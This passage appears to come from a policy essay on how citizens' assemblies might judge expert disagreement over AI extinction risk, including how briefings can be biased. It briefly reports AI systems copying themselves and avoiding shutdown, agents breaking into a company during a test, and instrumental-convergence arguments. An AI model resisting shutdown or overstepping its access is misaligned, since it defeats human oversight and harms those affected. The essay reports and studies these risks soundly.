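The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration still disagreed widely after eight weeks of reading, forecasting and talking online and by video. This suggests that they didn't disagree simply because one camp hadn't heard the other's best arguments. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' estimate of the risk moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

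Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically valuable thinking tasks by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would far surpass people at everything, how often systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

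They also started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of a species as widespread as ours is unlikely. The concerned group had in mind the many large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. It also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast. The eight premises form an argument of this kind, so a panel member who has decided how far to trust such arguments has already partly chosen which experts to defer to.

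The question's wording made the camps look further apart than they were. An event counted as a catastrophe only if it wiped out humanity or caused a collapse such as a population below one million for at least a million years. This excluded a world in which billions of people lived on but never regained control from AI, which is an AI catastrophe in the sense that matters to a panel. When participants considered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

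Participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would report that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of about 23 percentage points by only about one point.

In *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the same disagreement by using AI models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about extinction and find the underlying claims on which the speakers disagreed. About 40% of these disagreements were over what causes what, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts and 11% over values.

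Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, agree about what today's systems can do, and both think extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with many good systems available to contain a bad one, while Yampolskiy expects no second chance after a failure.

Koçak and colleagues say that the two sides rarely disagree about current facts. "Rarely" is too strong for one disagreement in five, but that is half what you would expect if people disagreed about facts as often as they mentioned them. The podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, and AI models did the classifying. Still, the result agrees with the adversarial collaboration, and it weakens the case for deference, because engineers know most about the systems that exist now, which are what the two camps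 disagree about least.

### Who argues better

Goldman suggested watching whether each side answers the other. People worried about AI catastrophe have a reason to complain that many critics haven't looked at their case. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The abstract's figure of just 21% who had heard of it doesn't match the detailed results.) A third had never heard of the problem of aligning AI with human goals or knew only its name. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

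This doesn't show that learning the ideas would persuade the doubters, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. The adversarial collaboration is the better test, because its sceptics spent 80 hours studying the arguments. They remained sceptical. Field's sample was also small. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

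Sceptics complain that nobody can explain where experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe come from. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that, unlike most forecasts people meet, these do not come from a validated model or method. They add that a government should be able to justify a costly policy to the people it restricts, which it can't do with a guess. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and warned of the danger, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*.

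This is a serious objection, but it applies as much to an estimate of 0.12% as to one of 20%. A lack of good numbers also doesn't favour going ahead with development, because a government that permits it exposes people to a danger the government cannot measure.

In the podcast study, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises behind them, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. If an argument needs all its premises, each extra one is another place where it can fail, though a novice might take the higher number as a sign of thoroughness.

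### Who agrees with whom

Goldman's second test is how many other experts agree, counting only those who might have disagreed. The institute found its concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Many of them had probably read the same few authors, so agreement among eleven of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among eleven people who had formed their views independently.

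The sceptics weren't independent either. Superforecasters learn similar habits, such as starting from how often comparable events have happened. For a danger with no precedent, that habit tends to produce a low estimate, and all nine might make the same mistake. Members of both groups also said their views in 2030 would depend a good deal on whether their peers had changed their minds by then. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect trusted peers to have noticed new evidence, not because they want to fit in.

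The AI Impacts surveys reach far more people, in many institutions and countries, so a small circle of friends can't explain their results. On this test, people worried about AI catastrophe have a modest advantage, at least for the claim that the risk is not negligible. The surveys can't support a stronger claim because respondents disagree about how large the risk is, with answers ranging from nearly 0% to 100%.

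Interviews with insiders are weaker evidence of agreement. In September 2026 Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, those who agreed tended to have something to say, and a large share of them worked in safety teams.

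### Who has the better credentials

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for the work on neural networks that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio are now among the most prominent people warning of catastrophe, while LeCun thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling AI. Their credentials give a juror no good way to choose between them. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize too, but that would be a poor reason to side with him.

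Some eminent people are on the worried side. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what might happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Its authors include Hinton and Bengio, senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford. An assembly member who thinks the subject is science fiction ought to know that people like these take it seriously. But their names don't show that most people with similar credentials expect a catastrophe, and because over twenty people signed the paper together, it is closer to one judgement than to twenty separate ones.

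Each group of experts lacks some of what the other knows. In Field's study, safety researchers were more familiar with arguments about future AI but slightly less familiar with the technical side of machine learning. Superforecasters have a formal record of good judgement but usually no training in AI. Which gap matters more depends on whether predicting AI catastrophe is mainly an engineering problem or a forecasting problem, and the experts have not settled that.

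### Who gains from being believed

Almost everyone in the dispute has something to gain. Researchers at AI companies earn their living from the technology they warn about, and warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. But a warning that led to strict laws could cost her employer a great deal of money. A statement that hurts the speaker's own side is usually better evidence than one that helps it, and a panel can't easily tell which kind these warnings are.

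Researchers at safety nonprofits depend on donors who think the danger is serious. If the field concluded that it wasn't, many of these researchers would need other jobs. Groups that gather expert opinion may have a similar conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration and referred some of the concerned participants to it. Nothing suggests that this changed the results, and the sceptics' figures got equal prominence, but an organiser should disclose Open Philanthropy's role.

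Some of the most confident doubters are investors. In *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, Lovely quotes David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two investors who became White House advisers on AI. Both dismissed the pessimists, and technology investors generally do better with less regulation. LeCun spent years at Meta and now runs a company that is trying to build a different kind of AI, so he gains if people conclude that today's approach is a dead end. Even Hanania's essay on which experts to trust carried an advertisement from an AI company hiring engineers.

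Academic critics have less money at stake, but scholars who have published a book or a well-known thesis don't like to abandon it. Those who study the present harms of AI also compete for attention and grants with those who study extinction risk. Superforecasters probably have the fewest conflicts of interest, since none of them needs AI to be dangerous or safe, and that counts in favour of the low estimates. But Goldman would warn that an honest forecaster may still know too little, and the superforecasters' record on AI suggests that they knew too little.

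### Who has been right so far

In the 2022 tournament, participants predicted how well AI would do on several tests by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compares those predictions with the results. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four such tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10%, compared with 25% for the experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress on these tests, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more.

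Well-known doubters have made similar mistakes. LeCun said in January 2022 that a language model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Little more than a year later, models were answering such questions correctly. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting that AI would get much more intelligent at every new generation of GPT models since 2019. Alexander is Pinker's opponent, so an organiser would want to check Pinker's original statements.

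After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea that AI would soon match people at everything. By September 2026 OpenAI had released its Astra model, and its president was hinting that an era of such AI was beginning, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article. A company president is not a neutral judge of that, but L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also reports that AI systems have been solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so Krishnan's conclusion was at least premature.

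Experts who worry about AI catastrophe have made wrong predictions too. Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need them. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan argues that a great deal has to happen before a capable AI system changes the world, and that this takes decades. The slow arrival of AI in many workplaces fits his view better than Hinton's.

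So the record up to 2026 favours people who expected AI to become capable quickly, but it is a weaker guide to who is right about catastrophe. The institute found little relation between how accurately participants had forecast the near term and how likely they thought extinction was. The incidents of 2026 don't settle who is right either. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July, they did something very like what Omohundro had predicted in 2008. But sceptics had said that smaller failures would come first and give engineers a chance to react, and this failure did give them that chance.

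The best hope is to score forecasts of events between those two extremes. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict losses as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Those forecasts will prove right or wrong within a few years, and scoring them may show who understands the larger risks. An assembly that met this year would not have those scores. For now, the AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at under 5%.

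### Whether members could rank the experts

Goldman wrote his tests for novices, but applying them here took a lot of searching, and the results conflict. The surveys slightly favour the worried. Comparing the two sides' interests favours the superforecasters, but the superforecasters' track record on AI progress counts against them. A member would have to weigh these results against each other, which she may not try to do.

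In an experiment by Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, mock jurors relied on an expert's credentials when his language was difficult. Goldman could defend them, since credentials are some evidence and they had little else to go on. But this strategy works only if the experts' credentials differ, and Hinton's and LeCun's are similar. Jurors who heard both men use equally difficult language would have to rely on something else, which Brewer feared would be the witness's manner. The experiment also doesn't show that the jurors chose correctly, or whether they would have used a track record if given one.

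Organisers could spare members the ranking by telling them only how many experts agree. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments that tested such messages on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. After reading one, the average person's estimate of the consensus was higher than that of about 71% of people who hadn't. For people's own beliefs about the science, the figure was only about 55%, where 50% would mean no effect. People seem to accept that the experts agree without fully adopting their view.

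A small change in belief can still be useful. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš et al., 2022) found that Czechs commonly thought only half of doctors trusted the vaccines, when about 90% did. Telling them the true figure raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the effect lasted for months.

### Why climate and vaccines are easier cases

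The Czech message worked by correcting a mistaken belief about what doctors thought. Nearly all the doctors agreed, most people didn't know that, and as far as anyone can tell, the doctors were right about the vaccines. None of these conditions clearly holds for AI catastrophe. A message giving only the median of 10% would leave out that a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. A reader could easily mistake the median for an estimate the field agrees on, like the warming that climate scientists expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide.

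Reporting the whole spread would be more honest, but it might make members dismiss the danger. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Aklin and Urpelainen found that even modest disagreement among scientists made people less willing to support action. Members might react to disagreement about AI in the same way, even though a spread from 0.12% to 20% is no reason to think the danger is small.

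In experiments on climate and vaccines, researchers can count a reader who moves towards the experts' view as better informed, because other evidence shows that the experts are right. But if a panel on AI catastrophe moved towards the experts' estimate of 10%, nobody could say whether it had become more accurate.

Organisers could report one fairly broad agreement, that the danger deserves serious attention. At least three-quarters of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or more, and 77% of Field's experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Superforecasters mostly give figures below 1%, but some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration found even their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said that his group considered a 1% risk high. A panel could reasonably defer to all these people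 on this point. But if it had set its risk limit at 1%, it would still not know whether the risk under present policy was above or below that limit.

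## Which briefing is easier to bias

A panel that cannot tell whether the risk is above or below its 1% limit is easy to sway. An AI company might want members to think the risk is far below the limit, and a campaign for a moratorium might want them to think it is far above. Either could shift members' views considerably without lying, by helping to choose which arguments they read or which experts they hear about.

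Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviewed 92 empirical studies of assemblies and similar panels and found substantial evidence that experts influence what members recommend. Newig doesn't consider this influence bad in itself, but it is more likely to become undue when time is short, when the subject is highly technical, or when organisers choose experts secretly or from too narrow a range. A panel on AI catastrophe would probably meet the first two conditions even if its organisers were honest.

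### Tilting the arguments

The simplest way to bias an argument-based briefing is to leave something out, which an organiser can do without saying anything false. An organiser who wanted members to dismiss the danger could teach them to count an agent's possible goals, use Dreamland to show why the counting fails, and stop there. Members who never heard about the robot that can't fetch coffee once it is switched off would probably conclude that the whole case for catastrophe had failed. An organiser who wanted to alarm them could teach the counting and leave out Dreamland.

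Members can't find a missing argument by reading more carefully. They could ask each speaker for the strongest point the reading pack omits, but this works only if the organisers have invited someone from the side whose argument was left out.

The order of the arguments matters too, since estimates of the risk fell in the AI Impacts poll when critics had the last word. An organiser could check for this by giving half the members a pack that ends with the critics and the other half a pack that ends with the replies, then polling them before any discussion. The check would detect only a large effect, because with 50 members in each half and opinion evenly divided, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more about one time in twenty.

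Campaigns may choose their content for its effect on people. Trippenbach and colleagues designed their 2025 message test to find out what would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative about AI. Extinction was the weakest of the six themes overall, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The researchers believe the danger of extinction is real, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They point out that a vivid story, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, can make such cases seem more common than they may be, and they treat this as a reason to use such stories. This is ordinary campaigning, but a campaign that helped to write a briefing could apply the same reasoning and present the harms that move members most instead of the steps in the argument that members need to judge. Organisers should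 ask anyone who offers material whether they have tested its wording, and what they were testing for.

### The more skilled speaker

An organiser can also favour one side by giving it the better speaker, and the better speaker may now be an AI system. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people in four experiments involving 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

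The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each kind of persuader raised agreement, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
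| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

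The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its length and speed, it made only about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive.

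Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People whose partner had made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had made things up. This is evidence against Allen's belief that false claims are hard to explain comprehensibly.

The participants were online volunteers discussing ordinary policies with strangers, so a panel might react differently to speakers it meets in person. The effect also faded, from an average shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. But a company trying to influence an assembly would only need the effect to last until the final vote.

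### When AI tools write or explain the material

Organisers may well use AI to prepare a briefing, because reading packs are long and some members won't finish them. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) would let AI turn a pack into podcasts, videos or images, but not weigh the competing views for members. They want human experts to help choose the evidence and produce the first draft.

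This is sensible, but the two tasks are hard to separate. A ten-minute podcast can't include everything in a forty-page pack, so making it involves choosing which objections to drop. Telling members that AI made the podcast would not solve this. Chwalisz and colleagues quote Shutaro Aoyama, who develops an AI tool for deliberation, as saying that transparency "doesn’t solve emergent framing effects". He means that the order of questions and the wording of summaries influence people even when nobody intends it.

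A member who asks a chatbot to explain instrumental convergence is in an even weaker position. Hackenburg and colleagues studied this kind of conversation, in which a fluent chatbot can make dozens of claims and no opponent answers them. If members do this separately at home, the organisers won't know what the chatbot said. The company that built it may also have an interest in the panel's verdict, and it can decide which positions its models will argue for.

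Judging by the debate experiments, the problem is less serious when AI argues on both sides. An organiser could have one model put the case for catastrophe, another put the case against, and the same experts check both. The organiser should also give both sides the same number of words, since the AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited its length and speed. They limited length and speed together, so it is unclear whether a word limit alone would be enough.

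### Tilting the list of experts

A briefing that reports what experts believe can be biased by cruder methods. An organiser could make the danger look tiny or alarming just by choosing which group of experts to quote, even if every figure is correct.

Another method is to collect signatures. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which claimed to refute the scientific consensus on climate change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied signing it.

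*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how American tobacco companies spent decades funding research and publicity to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled when scientists had largely established it. One company wrote in a 1969 memo that doubt was its product. A few eminent physicists, some of whom had worked with the tobacco industry, later helped cast doubt on acid rain and global warming.

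Members who knew only that these men were distinguished scientists would have had a reason to believe them. Anderson's checks on expertise and interests would have helped, but an organiser can disclose only the interests she knows about. The tobacco companies kept much of their role secret, and many of the documents revealing it became public only through lawsuits in the 1990s.

False balance, or presenting a small minority view as an equal side, can mislead people even if they have the correct figures. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave people the views of a panel of leading economists. For instance, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also saw a comment from one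 economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and knew that Koehler had chosen the comments this way.

On subjects where the economists largely agreed, people who saw the two comments thought there was less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. Koehler found similar effects with film reviews, though they were not large. They were biggest when participants had to rate each comment, which suggests that false balance has a stronger effect on people who pay attention to the speakers, as assembly members should.

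People judge arguments better when each side has a capable speaker, but hearing one speaker from each side can mislead them about how expert opinion divides. An organiser who wants members to judge the arguments should invite equal numbers of speakers from each side, while one who wants them to defer to experts should make clear what share of experts holds each view. An organiser who wants both could hold the debate and the session on expert opinion on different days, and tell members that the debate doesn't show how many experts are on each side.

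About half the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave an answer between 1% and 25%. A debate between someone who expects AI catastrophe and someone who thinks the idea absurd would also mislead, because it would leave out this middle half and their uncertainty.

### Manufactured agreement

Someone can manufacture agreement as well as doubt, though people who know the history of tobacco tend to look for manufactured doubt. Schachtman, who has worked on lawsuits over health risks for about 40 years, warns that Cheng's rule would give people a reason to stage a consensus. In Schachtman Law's *Manufacturing Consensus*, he predicts a spread of conferences held to declare one. He opposes what he calls the lawsuit industry, so he isn't neutral, but the incentive he describes is real.

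He also asks what a court should do if 40% of experts take one view, 38% take the other and 22% say they haven't studied the matter enough. Suppose 10,000 researchers were split this way over AI catastrophe. Each side could publish a letter with 1,000 signatures by persuading about a quarter of its supporters to sign. Both letters would be honest, but a panel that saw only one might think it represented the whole field.

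It is harder to manufacture the appearance of agreement when nearly all experts are on one side, because a good survey would show that a letter from the other side represents a small minority. When opinion is divided, a survey can't refute either side's letter so clearly. Each side can also accuse the other of behaving like the tobacco companies. Someone worried about AI can say that the industry is paying for doubt, and a doubter can say that a few wealthy donors have paid for the alarm. A panel can't use the tobacco case to decide who is right, because the scientific evidence about tobacco was already strong.

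An organiser could make one opinion look like agreement among experts by inviting several speakers from the same circle. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, a study of the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, compared 64 expert presentations with the question sessions that followed and found that the experts' topics influenced the later discussion but did not dominate it. It also cites earlier research by Muradova and colleagues, who found that panels were more likely to recommend a proposal when several experts had repeated it, though the experts may have repeated those proposals because they were good.

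### How well the safeguards work

The best evidence on printing replies comes from work on vaccines. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three laboratory experiments with 887 people. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion in which someone attacked the vaccine. The attack made people less favourable to vaccination, but less so when a supporter of the science answered it.

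A silent supporter helped little, and adding more supporters made no detectable difference, with five against one working no better than three against three. So an organiser who invites more speakers from the majority side to show that it is the majority may have little effect. Telling people beforehand how false balance can mislead them did help.

The first experiment used psychology students, and Schmid and colleagues limit their conclusion about the warning to highly educated people. The replies also came from the side that was right. Nobody knows which side is right about AI catastrophe, and a reply might protect a false belief just as well as a true one. Replies are still worth printing, but both sides should get the same number. The warning is harder to apply to AI catastrophe because it implies that one speaker represents a small minority, which would bias the briefing if experts are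 divided.

When there is a clear majority, saying so firmly seems to help. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the broader consensus. The two comments misled Koehler's participants even though they had exact percentages, so a plain sentence may work better than a table. For AI, an accurate sentence would have to say that experts disagree widely.

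Printing the source beside each argument may do little to change how much the argument persuades readers. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Most readers believed the label they saw. The messages raised support by about 10 points on average, and the label made no significant difference to that effect.

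Disclosing interests may still be useful despite this result. Both labels described the author as an expert, and neither suggested that the author would gain from being believed. "Written by an employee of a company that sells the product" might have more effect than "written by AI". But almost every expert on AI catastrophe has some interest in the question, so members may learn to ignore the labels. It would help more to state which view the expert's interest favors and whether the expert is arguing for or against that view.

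Members could also choose some of the witnesses themselves. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, includes this in its guidance on assemblies, along with an advisory group to check that the materials are balanced. The Dutch climate assembly of 2025 went further and let members decide, as far as possible, which experts to invite. *The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, describes a survey experiment designed to test whether the wider public trusts the experts' information more when told that members chose the experts. But people might trust even a one-sided list more because members chose it.

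Letting members choose the witnesses would make it harder for an organiser to exclude a whole camp. It would not help much if members had heard of only a few famous people, or if they had to choose from the organiser's own shortlist. A better version would let each camp nominate its own witnesses and have members choose some from each list.

### Catching a biased briefing

No safeguard will stop every attempt, so it matters who could notice one and what they would need.

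| Bias | Who could notice | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| A missing argument | A speaker from the side that lost it | Access to the pack before members read it |
| A false or misleading claim | An opponent in the room | Time to reply, and members who can follow the reply |
| One side making far more claims | Anyone who counts them | A written record of both cases |
| An unrepresentative list of experts | A journalist, or a member at home | The full list, and an independent survey of the field |
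| A letter presented as a consensus | Anyone who knows the field | The number of people asked as well as the number who signed |
| Hidden payments | A journalist or a court | Financial records, which may take years to emerge |

An opponent can answer a bad argument in the room, before it affects the vote, and nobody needs to know who paid for the argument or how many people believe it. But the opponent has to recognise the flaw, and members have to see that the answer is good. That is realistic for the theorem about counting goals, which Dreamland challenges in a few minutes. It is much less realistic for a claim about how often safety tests fail, because members could not tell whether the speaker or the critic had the better data.

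Outsiders can check for bias more easily in a list of experts than in a selection of arguments. A reporter who knows nothing about AI can look up where the speakers work and compare their estimates with a published survey. She can do this even after the assembly has finished, while the government is still considering the assembly's advice. But if she suspects that the organisers chose the arguments unfairly, she has no list of all the good arguments to compare theirs with.

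At present she might not get far, because organisers often don't publish enough. Roberts et al. (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, reviewed 23 panels and found that all the reports gave some demographic details of the citizens, but not of the experts. According to The Loop's *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion*, the way organisers find and select experts isn't transparent either. They could fix this with little effort by publishing who they considered, who they invited and who declined, with the reasons for each choice.

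So a briefing that reports expert opinion is easier to bias than one that teaches the arguments, since changing a few names can change the answer. It is also easier to check, if organisers publish their choices. The check works best against large distortions. Readers could use the AI Impacts surveys to refute a briefing which said that nearly all researchers expect extinction, or that almost none take the risk seriously. They could not use the surveys to tell whether a panel of three worried experts and three doubters was fair, because that depends on where the organiser draws the line between worry and doubt.
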